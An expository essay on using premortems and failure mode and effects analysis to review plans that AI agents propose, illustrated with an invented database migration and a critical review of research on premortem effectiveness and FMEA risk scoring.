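# Premortems, failure mode analysis and hazard analysis of plans proposed by AI

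## Plans, hazards and losses: the basic notions

Hazard analysis is a structured search for ways a system or plan could cause harm, done before anyone relies on it. Engineers began writing procedures for it in the mid-twentieth century, first for military equipment and later for chemical plants. Four methods for anticipating problems have since spread well beyond their original fields: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) and the premortem, which comes from psychology.

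These methods can now be applied to plans written by AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages. It can write out a plan before it acts, and someone then has to decide whether to let the plan run. How much the older methods help with that decision depends partly on distinguishing a few words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

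### Loss, hazard and failure

A loss is an outcome that the people concerned want to avoid. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines losses in terms of what stakeholders value, and its examples include death, injury, pollution, a failed mission and leaked information. The stakeholders choose the losses before the analysis begins.

A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some conditions that can occur. Those conditions often lie outside the system. If a chemical plant releases a toxic cloud and the wind carries it away from everyone, the release is still a hazard, even though it causes no loss. Leveson and Thomas distinguish hazards from losses because engineers can do something about the release, but they cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the nearest town is.

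A failure is narrower. Under Leveson's 1995 definition, which Ladkin quotes, a system or component fails when it does not or cannot perform its intended function for a specified time under specified conditions. Because the definition refers to the intended function, a component can perform that function perfectly and still contribute to a disaster if the designers chose it badly.

With a gas cooker, the loss to avoid might be an explosion in the kitchen, and the hazard is unburnt gas collecting in the room. If someone smells the gas and opens a window before anything makes a spark, the hazard ends without a loss. If the bulb inside the oven burns out, that is a failure, because the bulb no longer gives light, but it releases no gas and puts nobody in danger. If a pan of soup boils over and puts out the flame on an old cooker, the valve stays open, as the cook left it, and the burner keeps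 delivering gas, as it should. The kitchen then fills with gas even though no part has failed.

A cause is the event or condition that brings about a hazard, such as the soup boiling over in the kitchen example. An effect is what follows from a failure. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) traces effects upwards in levels, from the item itself to the next larger assembly and then to the whole system. The local effect of the dead bulb is a dark oven, and there is no effect on the safety of the kitchen. A safeguard is anything that prevents a hazard or limits the harm from it. For example, newer cookers have a heat sensor that shuts the valve when the flame goes out. Opening the window is also a safeguard, but a less dependable one.

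Risk combines how bad a loss would be with how likely it is. The military standard applies a version of this idea to single failure modes, which are specific ways in which a component or step does not do what it is meant to do. It defines a failure mode's criticality as a relative measure of its consequences and how often it occurs. Severity, in the same standard, considers only the worst consequence that could follow, regardless of frequency.

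People who know these terms still confuse them. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing "brake failure" as a hazard, since it is a possible cause of one. An analyst who starts with a list of broken parts will tend to overlook hazards that can arise when every part works. Leveson and Thomas also exclude states that the system must be in to do its job. An aircraft in flight could crash, but eliminating flight would defeat the aircraft's purpose. A lit burner is likewise not a hazard, since a burner must be lit to heat anything.

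A system can cause harm even when every part works as intended. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on the region's ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the devices, which disabled the cars as designed. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), a paper on MIT's site for STPA, says that failed components still cause many losses, but that losses from interactions like this one are growing in number and importance. STPA's developers designed the method for such losses, so the claim about a trend calls for some caution, though the ferry example doesn't depend on it.

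### A plan compared with a system

Leveson and Thomas define a system as a set of components that act together as a whole towards a common goal. A plan is an ordered set of intended actions with a goal, written down before anyone starts carrying them out. Engineers built most of their methods for systems, and these methods rely on many features that a plan lacks.

Hazard analysis can take a lot of time. *Safety first* (2016), an article from the Society of Chemical Industry, reports that the study from which HAZOP grew occupied three people for three days a week over four months, or roughly 150 person-days for one plant. Later studies are shorter, though *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a Finnish review of methods for nuclear plant control systems, still estimates several weeks for a HAZOP. A chemical plant may run for decades, so a long study can be well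 worth the effort. An AI agent can write a plan in less than a minute, and the people who asked for it may want to run it once, that afternoon, which would leave no time for a study of several weeks.

Failure mode analysis also depends on documentation. The US Department of Defense standard has the analyst work from specifications, drawings and reliability data, begin early in the design and revise the analysis as the design changes. These documents draw on experience. Teikari notes that engineers know how hardware tends to fail from operating it and from the manufacturers' instructions, whereas the failure modes of software are generally unknown. Analysts have even less information about a plan that nobody has run before, because it has no operating record and its author may have described only the steps.

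A plan lists actions but leaves out nearly all the conditions they will meet, such as who else is using the machine, which other programs depend on it, and how a tool behaves in an unusual case. Leveson and Thomas recount a planned test in which a US Navy pilot, following his instructions, aimed at the aircraft in front of him and fired a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that the weapons software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy missile's path, so the software fired a live missile instead. A reviewer could not have found this hazard by reading the plan alone, because it came from the aircraft used in the test.

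So a hazard is a property of the system in which a plan runs, and the same few lines can be harmless on one server and do serious damage on another. To review a plan, a reviewer also needs information about that system, which must come from a source other than the plan.

The contrast is not absolute, because factories also run on written procedures, which are a kind of plan, and engineers have applied their methods to these. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) reports that the 2015 edition of a standard guide to HAZOP demonstrated the method on a written procedure, and that the study found the procedure itself to be dangerous. But factory operators repeat a procedure for years in a plant they know, while an agent may be carrying out its plan for the first time in a setting it doesn't know.

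### Planner, reviewer and executor

When an AI system proposes a plan for approval, the process involves three roles. The planner receives a goal and writes the plan. The reviewer, who may be a person or another AI system, examines the plan and approves it, rejects it or returns it with objections. The executor carries out the approved plan. One agent can be both planner and executor, in which case only the reviewer's approval separates planning from execution.

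This arrangement is useful because mistakes in a plan do little harm before approval. The planner may have looked around the system to gather information, but it has changed nothing, so rejecting the plan wastes only the effort of writing and reading it. After approval, mistakes can do more harm, and some actions (deleting data, sending money, publishing a document) may be impossible to undo.

A reviewer's ability to catch problems depends on what they learn from the plan, what they already know about the system, and what they have the time and permissions to inspect. A second AI system that receives only the plan starts with the same gaps that the planner left in it. An experienced administrator starts with fewer gaps but may have many other plans to review that day.

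Approval also applies only to the steps as written and to the system as it stood at the time of the review. The system can change before the executor starts. The executor can also carry out a sound plan badly, or improvise when a step returns an error, so that what happens differs from what the reviewer approved. A reviewer can guard against some of this by asking for checks between steps or for a point at which the executor must stop and ask. Too much caution also has a downside, since rejecting every plan would prevent every loss that plans can cause but would also keep the agent from doing any work.

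### Where the four methods come from

FMEA is the oldest of the four. IEEE's overview, *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, dates it to US military work in the 1940s and its first formal procedure to 1949. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, points out that Ford and Toyota were both using the method before 1977, although some writers credit Ford with creating it that year. FMEA starts from the failure of a part, so the analyst asks how each component or step might fail to do its job. The military standard of 1980 expressly excludes software.

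HAZOP comes from the British chemical company ICI. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, a production manager, Ken Gee, applied "critical examination", a technique ICI used for questioning management decisions, to the design of a phenol plant in the early 1960s. Crawley places that study in 1964, the first trial of the full method in 1968 and the first published guide in 1977. In HAZOP the basic problem is a deviation, which is a departure from what the designers intended and can occur even when nothing is broken. Examples are too much flow in a pipe and flow in the wrong direction.

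Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA. She set out its underlying theory of accidents in a 2012 book and published the handbook with John Thomas in 2018. STPA treats safety as a matter of control. On this view, accidents happen when the commands that people and software give do not keep the system within safe limits, and a command can be unsafe even if the person or software that gave it was working as designed. Leveson and Thomas therefore do not assume that the specified functions are safe and correct. This is the sharpest disagreement among the engineering methods, because an analyst who looks only for departures from a specification has no reason to question the specification.

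The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the premortem in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article. The premortem uses the broadest and least technical notion of failure. The team imagines that the whole project has already failed, and each member explains why. They don't work through a list of parts or draw a diagram, so a premortem is quick, but its results depend on what the members happen to think of.

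### The example: moving a customer database

A single invented case allows a comparison of the four methods on equal terms. A company keeps its customer records in a database on an old server and asks an AI agent to move them to a new one. The agent proposes this plan:

1. Back up the database.
2. Copy the database to the new server.
3. Compare the row counts of the two copies, that is, the number of records in each table.
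4. Redirect the application that customers use, so that it reads from and writes to the new server.
5. Wipe the old server.

The agent is the planner, and will also be the executor if the plan goes ahead. The reviewer is whoever in the company must approve the plan. The plan appears sensible, with a backup at the start, a check in the middle and the irreversible step at the end.

Three facts about the company's system appear nowhere in it:

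- Customers keep writing data while the copy is under way. The application stays open, and people go on placing orders and changing their addresses.
- The backup from step 1 sits on the old server's own disk.
- Once a month a billing job, a small program that draws up the customers' invoices, reads the old database directly. Nobody ever documented it.

The first fact is common knowledge in the company. Somebody could discover the second by checking where the backup file goes. The employee who wrote the billing job has left, and the job runs only once a month, so checking which programs are active on the server would not reveal it on most days.

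## Assumed failure: the premortem

In a premortem, a team imagines that the plan has failed and explains why. It is the quickest of the four methods to try on the database plan. Because "failure" can mean so many things, the team's list tends to mix losses ("customers left us"), hazards ("we had no usable backup") and causes ("we started too late").

### Klein's procedure

Klein described the exercise in a 2003 book and again in his 2007 article. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout for the US agency's own teams, condenses the version in the book. Collins, in *The premortem*, summarizes the article and the research behind it. Put together, the two versions run as follows:

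1. The team learns the plan, from a briefing if necessary.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed. In the book, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a complete and embarrassing disaster, but the ball doesn't show what caused it.
3. Each person spends about three minutes writing down reasons for the failure, including reasons that they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or for political reasons.
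4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and someone writes it where everyone can see it. They keep going round until all the lists run out.
5. The team changes the plan to deal with the two or three most worrying reasons, then arranges another meeting about the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list and looks for signs that any of these problems is developing.

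Klein's version takes about an hour. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a report by EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, describes one that takes about three hours. The team writes in silence for up to 20 minutes, and the report advises the facilitator to move on once fewer than a fifth of the team are writing at the same time. It also recommends inviting a "wild card", someone with broad experience who does not work on the project.

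The last of Klein's steps can still help when an agent finishes its work in an afternoon, because some harm appears late. In the database example, the billing job might not run until weeks after the move, and a team that still had its list would be more likely to recognize the problem.

According to the National Weather Service, Klein recommends assuming that a plan has failed because people who merely ask how it could go wrong still believe it will work, and this belief limits what they think of. That is plausible, but several other parts of the procedure could also produce a benefit.

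### What could make it work

One part of a premortem is treating the failure as certain. When a manager asks what might go wrong, people can reply that probably nothing will, but that answer is no longer available once the manager has said that the plan failed.

A premortem also changes the viewpoint in time. Psychologists use the term "prospective hindsight" for explaining a future event as though it had already happened. The event is usually treated as certain too, but a leader could separate the two. Asking "This plan will fail. Why?" makes failure certain but leaves it in the future. The leader could instead put the outcome in the past without making it certain, by saying "The project ended last month and we haven't heard the result. If it failed, why?"

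Looking back may also lead participants to consider too few causes. *Hindsight bias* (2012) describes how people who know the outcome of a real event often settle on a single cause and neglect other reasonable explanations. If imagined outcomes have the same effect, a participant could write down one convincing story and stop. Klein's instruction to list every reason works against this, as does collecting lists from several people.

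Participants write silently because, as EFCOG notes, the most vocal people dominate ordinary brainstorming, and others follow them or go off on a tangent. *Premortem*, a poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott on two experiments, cites a 1991 meta-analysis in which groups that brainstormed together produced fewer unique ideas than people who worked individually.

Finally, the exercise gives people permission to dissent. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, a consultancy's account, notes that teams are usually most harmonious at the start of a project, so anyone who raises a problem can seem disloyal. In a premortem, raising problems is the task. McDermott (2023) remembers attending one of Klein's as a new graduate and feeling pressure to show that she belonged by saying something insightful, so the pressure to fit in now encouraged criticism.

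One of Klein's examples, which Collins retells, shows why this could matter. A team was developing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help but had been reluctant to mention it, and the team adopted it. The premortem got both the silent member and the developers to share what they already knew.

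### The 30% figure

People who recommend the premortem often say that it improves foresight by 30%. The number comes from research that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989 in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*. According to Collins, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good.

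Klein's 2007 article instead credits prospective hindsight with a 30% increase in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". The word "correctly" turns a count of reasons into a measure of accuracy. EFCOG, relying on Klein's article, reports an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. The original count supports only the more modest claim that someone who would have listed ten reasons lists thirteen. The extra three could be serious dangers, trivial ones, or restatements of the first ten.

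We also can't attribute the 30% to certainty or the viewpoint in time alone, because the two change together in the contrast that Collins describes. Later experiments on confidence provide some evidence on this question.

### Effects on confidence

*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) compared the premortem with other ways of examining a plan. In Collins's account of the experiment, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak, under five conditions that included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. The premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem condition.

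The list of cons is the most useful comparison for understanding why a premortem works. In both tasks people give only bad news, but in a premortem they also assume that the plan has already failed. Veinott and colleagues attribute the premortem's effect to this certainty and to the focus on reasons for failure. Their result fits that explanation, but a premortem also has people look back, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of certainty.

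Keysor and colleagues tested whether imagining any outcome as having already happened would have the same effect. They gave 53 students an email from their university's IT department about a possible security breach, which told them to change their passwords within five days or lose access to the network. Some students imagined that this plan had failed completely (the premortem group), others imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two groups, which didn't differ from each other. The students who imagined success were also looking back on a certain outcome, so certainty and hindsight can't produce the effect by themselves, and it must also depend on what people have to explain.

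Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, offer a possible reason. They proposed, and tested in three experiments, that explaining any plausible alternative outcome makes people consider several alternatives, which reduces bias in their judgments. The alternative need not be the opposite of what they expect. Explaining why a plan succeeded does not count as explaining an alternative if the person already expects it to succeed. On this view, a premortem helps because it makes people explain an outcome they did not expect, and total failure is only one such outcome.

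In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues compared premortems by individuals with premortems by groups. They found no significant difference in confidence or how well students felt they understood the plan, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also did not compare how many reasons for failure individuals and groups produced, which is where working with people who have different knowledge would be most likely to help.

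Lower confidence isn't obviously an improvement. Nobody carried out the lockdown plan, so there was no outcome to check the students' ratings against. Overconfident people benefit from losing some confidence, but a reviewer who becomes more doubtful about a sound plan gains nothing and may reject it. The quality of the reasons a premortem produces is therefore a better test.

### Effects on the reasons people find

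In *How to catch a black swan* (2016), Gallop, Willy and Bischoff provide the best evidence on quality. They randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the same plan, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse.

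A panel of senior faculty members scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used. A risk counted as a "quality risk" only if it scored above 70 on both. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check whether a team had foreseen the "black swans", potentially catastrophic and hard-to-predict events, that the real project had missed. Collins reports that the premortem teams identified significantly more quality risks, proposed better changes and were better at finding the black swans.

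The comparison with history makes this study more persuasive than a count of reasons, because the black swans had been real dangers. But the 101 participants made up only about 20 teams. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the same research, reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it was not superior on every measure. The study compared the premortem with brainstorming, so the result doesn't show how premortem teams would do against teams using FMEA or HAZOP.

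The records of the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, provide evidence from ordinary work. EFCOG examined 39 premortems there, in which teams identified 1,232 risks. Sessions averaged 32 risks and ranged from 11 to 60. In projects that went on to draw up a risk register, the official list of risks that a project manages, 313 of the 425 registered risks (74%) came from premortems. Staff found the other 112 in later activity-by-activity reviews.

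EFCOG concludes that premortems elicit risks far more efficiently than other techniques. Premortems are fast, but the records don't support the comparison. The premortem always came first, when the obvious risks had yet to be found, and no similar project started with a different method. The 74% figure also doesn't measure recall, the share of the real hazards that an analysis finds, because a register contains only the risks that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many both exercises missed.

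Later reviews found 112 risks that the premortems had missed. High, moderate and low risks appeared in similar proportions among these and among the premortem risks, so the premortems had missed serious problems as well as minor ones. EFCOG suggests that the later reviews found these risks because the teams knew more about their projects by then and because the reviews used lists of topics to direct people's attention. Both explanations imply that a team relying on memory at the start of a project will miss important risks.

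### From reasons to results

Listing reasons why a plan might fail improves the plan only if someone then changes it. *Premortem light* (2016) reports a rare test of what happens when people carry out the plans they have examined. Forty-eight students in the officer-training program at Michigan Tech, a US university, worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made significantly fewer errors. The premortem did not increase the total time on the course.

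The same teams used both methods, so differences in ability between teams can't easily explain the result. This is encouraging for short plans, and most plans by AI agents are short. But the cadets wrote, checked and carried out their own plans, so a problem they thought of could affect their behaviour even if they never changed the plan. When someone else reviews the plan, the executor gets this benefit only if the reviewer passes the concern on.

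Results from larger projects are less encouraging. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams (68 people) developing games over a year. The teams conducted premortems early on and came up with an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent or reduce the problems. Many of the reasons concerned excessive complexity, such as too many levels. Yet surprisingly few teams cut back their designs, even though they had correctly seen that a smaller game would be safer.

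An approval process could help here. A game team can ignore its own list and carry on, but an agent that needs a reviewer's approval can't start until the reviewer is satisfied. The reviewer can therefore insist on changes, provided the reviewer can recognize which reasons justify them.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. Participants predicted basketball playoffs, made fantasy football predictions, set themselves health goals or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined a bad result and listed reasons for it. Depending on the study, others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But participants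 blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

Some of these explanations were surely reasonable, because luck does influence basketball and fantasy football. But luck plays the same part whether people imagine winning or losing, so it can't account for the difference between the conditions. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, people imagined themselves or someone else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. The results suggest that a change of viewpoint in time affects whether people name stable causes, such as ability, or changeable ones, such as luck. The kind of explanation a premortem produces may therefore depend on how far ahead the leader places the failure.

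Gandhi and colleagues studied people explaining their own failures. A reviewer explaining the failure of someone else's plan has less reason to protect their self-image, which is one argument for involving someone other than the plan's author in the premortem. External causes are still useful in hazard analysis, since many hazards come from conditions that the plan leaves out. They become a problem when a team names one that nobody can do anything about, such as an unlucky power cut, and then stops looking for causes in the plan.

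### A premortem of the database plan

Suppose that the company asks three employees to examine the agent's plan: a developer who maintains the customer application, the administrator of the old server, and a clerk from the accounts department. The leader tells them that six weeks have passed, that the agent completed all five steps, and that the move was a disaster. After three minutes of writing, they read out these reasons:

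- **Developer:** "Orders have disappeared. Customers went on buying while the agent was copying, and some of those orders never reached the new server."
- **Developer:** "Parcels are going to old addresses. The row counts matched, because changing an address doesn't add a row."
- **Administrator:** "We tried to restore the backup, but it was on the disk that the agent wiped."
- **Clerk:** "No invoices went out this month."

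In a few minutes, the developer has found a problem with step 2 and a weakness in the check in step 3, and the administrator has found that step 5 destroys the safeguard from step 1. The company can stop customers from writing data during the copy, compare the contents of the records as well as their number, and put the backup on another machine.

The clerk has named a loss without knowing its cause. The employee who wrote the billing job has left, so the others may not know what produces the invoices either. But the question is now on the whiteboard, and even without an answer, the team can keep the old server intact until the next invoices have gone out.

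Suppose the clerk is on holiday and a second developer takes part instead. The procedure is the same, and the participants may be just as honest and imaginative. They might add several technical reasons to the list, but the invoices don't come up. The administrator, remembering an earlier migration, might write that "some other program was still using the old database". That guess would be right, but it doesn't identify the program. If someone tested it by checking which programs were active on the server that day, they would probably find nothing and cross the reason off.

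The people who wrote the shorter list may not notice that it is incomplete. *Managing Overconfidence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a 1988 experiment by Dubé-Rioux and Russo with managers in the hospitality industry. It used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. The researchers removed six of the twelve causes from one branch, leaving an "all other" category. If the managers had noticed what was missing, they should have moved the probability of those six causes into that category, but they moved very little of it. The problem is harder in a premortem because people start with a blank sheet, without an "all other" category to remind them that something is missing.

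### A language model in the participant's seat

When a language model reviews the plan, a prompt can easily reproduce some parts of the premortem, such as the certainty that the plan has failed and the viewpoint from the future. Experiments on models are needed to find out whether this wording helps them in the way it helps people, because the human results depend on how people's confidence and attention respond to it.

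Permission to dissent should matter less for a model than for a person, because a model has no colleagues to fear or promotion to lose. In Klein's military project, someone knew about the problem and had kept quiet, whereas a model reviewing the database plan is more likely not to know the relevant fact.

Independent writing is hard to reproduce with a single model. The company could run the same model in five separate sessions so that no list influenced another. But when people write alone, their lists differ partly because their jobs have taught them different things, as with the developer and the clerk. The five sessions share the same training and, if each receives only the plan, the same gaps in their information about the company. All five might give a good warning about the backup but miss the problem with the invoices.

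If the same model also wrote the plan, the overlap extends to the plan's assumptions. The agent may have left the billing job out because it assumed that only the customer application used the database. Telling the reviewing model that the plan failed contradicts the belief that the plan will work, but not the assumption about the database. The model could explain the failure in detail and still take for granted that nothing else reads the database. Giving each session different information about the system would come closer to assembling a team of people with different jobs. One session might receive a description of the accounts department's monthly work, and another might receive the old database's connection log for the past several weeks, where the billing job would appear.

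## Failure modes: FMEA

People in a premortem start with a blank sheet, whereas people doing an FMEA work through a list of parts or steps. The list keeps them from skipping an item because the conversation has moved on, but they still have to think of how each item could go wrong.

### The worksheet

Analysts record an FMEA in a table with one row for each failure mode. Each row lists the cause of the failure, its local effect, its end effect, and the current control, which is any safeguard already in place. The local effect is what happens at the step itself, and the end effect is what happens to the whole system or to the people who depend on it.

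These rows cover the copy and the row count in the database plan:

| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Local effect | End effect | Current control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Copy | Stops before the end | The network connection drops | Some records never reach the new server | Customers can't find their orders | Row count |
| 2. Copy | Misses address changes made during the copy | The application stays open | The new server holds old addresses | Parcels go to the wrong homes | Row count |
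| 3. Row count | Shows a difference although the copy finished | Customers place orders between the two counts | The agent repeats the copy | The move takes longer | None |
| 3. Row count | Shows a real gap, and the agent carries on | The agent puts the gap down to new orders | The agent accepts an incomplete copy | Orders disappear when the agent wipes the old server | None |

If the connection drops halfway through the copy, the new database will have far fewer rows than the old one, so comparing row counts will detect the failure. As the developer pointed out in the premortem, this check won't detect the missed address changes. Counts can also match when the databases hold different records, for instance if one customer closes an account and another opens one. To find both kinds of difference, the agent could compute a checksum (a short code derived from the data) for each record on both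 servers and compare the results.

Whether the row count has failed in this case depends on what the analyst records as its purpose. The plan includes the count to confirm that the copy is faithful, and by that standard it has failed. An analyst who takes the plan's wording literally would record the purpose as comparing two numbers, which the step did correctly, and would leave the failure out of the worksheet.

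### Design FMEA and process FMEA

Teikari distinguishes FMEA of a product from FMEA of a process. Analysts doing product FMEA, which the car industry calls design FMEA, examine how an item's failure modes affect the way the product works. In process FMEA, they examine the work of building, using or maintaining it. For the database move, a design FMEA would have rows for the new server's disks, memory and database software. A process FMEA has rows for backing up, copying and counting. It fits a plan better because a plan consists of actions.

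Process FMEA also covers effects on whoever receives the result of the work. According to VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), a white paper from the German car industry, the severity score in a process FMEA now covers effects on the company's own plant, the plant that receives the parts and the end user. A reviewer of the database plan could likewise consider effects on the agent's next step, other programs that use the data, and customers. The reviewer might then ask what else reads the old database. But the worksheet has no obvious place for the answer, because a successful wipe in step 5 breaks the billing job but doesn't count as a failure mode.

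### The risk priority number

Teams often list more failure modes than they can deal with, so they score each one from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection is how likely the failure is to escape notice until it does harm, so a 10 means existing controls would almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000.

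The detection score depends on how well the reviewer understands the check. The missed address changes, for example, might score 6 for severity and 8 for occurrence. A reviewer who thinks that matching row counts prove the copy is good might give detection a 2, for an RPN of 96. A reviewer who knows that the contents can differ even when the counts match might give it a 9, for an RPN of 432. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* selected only failure modes with an RPN of at least 100 for further evaluation. With that cut-off, the mistaken reviewer would drop this failure mode.

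A correction sheet from AIAG (2020), the American car industry's standards group, shows that the industry's detection score depends partly on whether the test method is proven. For a plan proposed by an AI, the reviewer would also need to ask what the method is proven to detect. A row count, for example, can reveal missing rows but not wrong values in the rows that are there.

Even when the scores are accurate, the RPN can hide a large difference in severity. A failure mode that scores 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection has an RPN of 54, and so does one that scores 3, 6 and 3. In the database move, the first might be the permanent loss of every customer record and the second a page that loads slowly for an hour.

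Multiplying the scores treats them as amounts, but they are ranks. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that a score of 4 is higher than a score of 2 but not necessarily twice as high. On the occurrence scale in their hospital study, 5 meant once every six months, 8 meant about once a month, and 9 meant once every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 makes a failure six times as frequent and raises its RPN by 60%. Going from 8 to 9 makes it eight or nine times as frequent but raises the RPN by only 12.5%.

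The effect of one extra point on the RPN also depends on the other scores. Shebl and colleagues compare two failure modes that both have an RPN of 192. One has a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8, while the other has a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the RPN of the milder failure but only 24 to that of the more serious one. They also cite work by Bowles showing that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible RPNs. For example, no RPN falls between 900 and 1,000, while 24 combinations of scores give 60.

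This affected the rankings in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre. Coaching a patient's breathing when it wasn't needed had the highest RPN, 400, from scores of 5, 8 and 10. Staff overriding a failed check of the radiation dose ranked below it, with an RPN of 360 and a severity of 9. The centre might have good reasons to deal with the coaching problem first, since it seemed likely to happen more often, but the higher RPN alone doesn't justify doing so.

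### Action priority

The car industry had a partial remedy before it gave up the RPN. According to Quality Digest (2020), the older approach required attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. An earlier edition of SAE International's engineering standard J1739 had also played down RPN thresholds for deciding when to act.

In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with "action priority" tables (AIAG, 2019). SAE International added the method to its standard *J1739* in 2021. Teams still score severity, occurrence and detection, but they look up the combination in a table instead of multiplying the scores. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* explains that each combination gets one of three priority rankings. If the priority is high, the team must either find a further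 action or justify leaving things as they are.

The tables give the most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. Quality Digest shows why with two failure modes that both have an RPN of 240. One scores 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, so the factory catches most of the defects, but any that escape could kill a customer. The other scores 3, 8 and 10, so most of the defects reach customers but cause only minor annoyance.

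A lookup table avoids the arithmetic problem because the people who write it can judge each combination of scores directly instead of treating ranks as amounts. But it sorts 1,000 possible combinations into only three priority levels, so very different failure modes must sometimes get the same one. The table also can't correct a detection score from someone who misunderstood the check, so its usefulness depends on whether people can score failure modes consistently.

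### How consistently teams score

Much of the evidence on this comes from hospitals, partly because they adopted FMEA and kept using the RPN. In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) had two teams in the same English hospital trust analyse the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. Both teams received the same training and the same start and end points for the process, and each met four times for 90 minutes, a total of 42 person-hours per team.

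The teams drew similar maps of the process, and each listed 50 failures. Only 17 failures appeared on both lists, about a third of each, and the teams never gave a shared failure the same RPN. One team gave "drug out of stock" an RPN of 16, and the other gave it 210. The highest RPN was 168 on one list and 576 on the other. If the hospital had acted on every failure with an RPN of 168 or more, it would have addressed three failures from one list and 34 from the other.

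The teams' top five failures did not overlap at all, so the teams differed in more than how harshly they scored. The hospital could not have solved the problem by ignoring the cut-off and dealing with each team's worst failures first. Shebl suggests that the teams' membership may explain some of the differences. The team with a laboratory manager treated laboratory analysis as a separate step, while the team with four pharmacists put two pharmacy reviews in its map.

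Shebl and colleagues later compared the two analyses with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, which neither team had included even though they were happening in both teams' hospitals. The teams' occurrence scores also had little relation to how often staff reported each kind of failure. Staff don't report everything, so this doesn't prove that the teams overestimated how often failures happen.

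Two teams can't show how much FMEAs vary in general, but studies of individual raters also found large differences. In the lung radiotherapy study, raters' scores for half of the 34 failure modes sent out for scoring differed by more than five points on at least one of the ten-point scales. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* covered 87 failure modes in a radiation treatment, and each rater's highest RPN ranged from 90 to 420. Some doctors and therapists in that study left scores blank because they couldn't judge them accurately.

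People seem to agree more about severity than about detection, at least when they come from different professions. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025) had three medical physicists score 96 failure modes in a cancer treatment that tracks the tumour as it moves. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and they count anything below 0.5 as low. The physicists agreed well on severity in every part of the process, with values from 0.83 to 0.95.

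Three radiation therapists then scored two parts of the process as well. When Koh and colleagues combined both professions' scores, agreement on detection fell from 0.95 to 0.39 in one part and from 0.89 to 0.30 in the other. Six raters are very few, and the study can't show which profession was right. But the result is plausible, because the people who work with a check every day and the people who designed it may each know things about it that the others don't.

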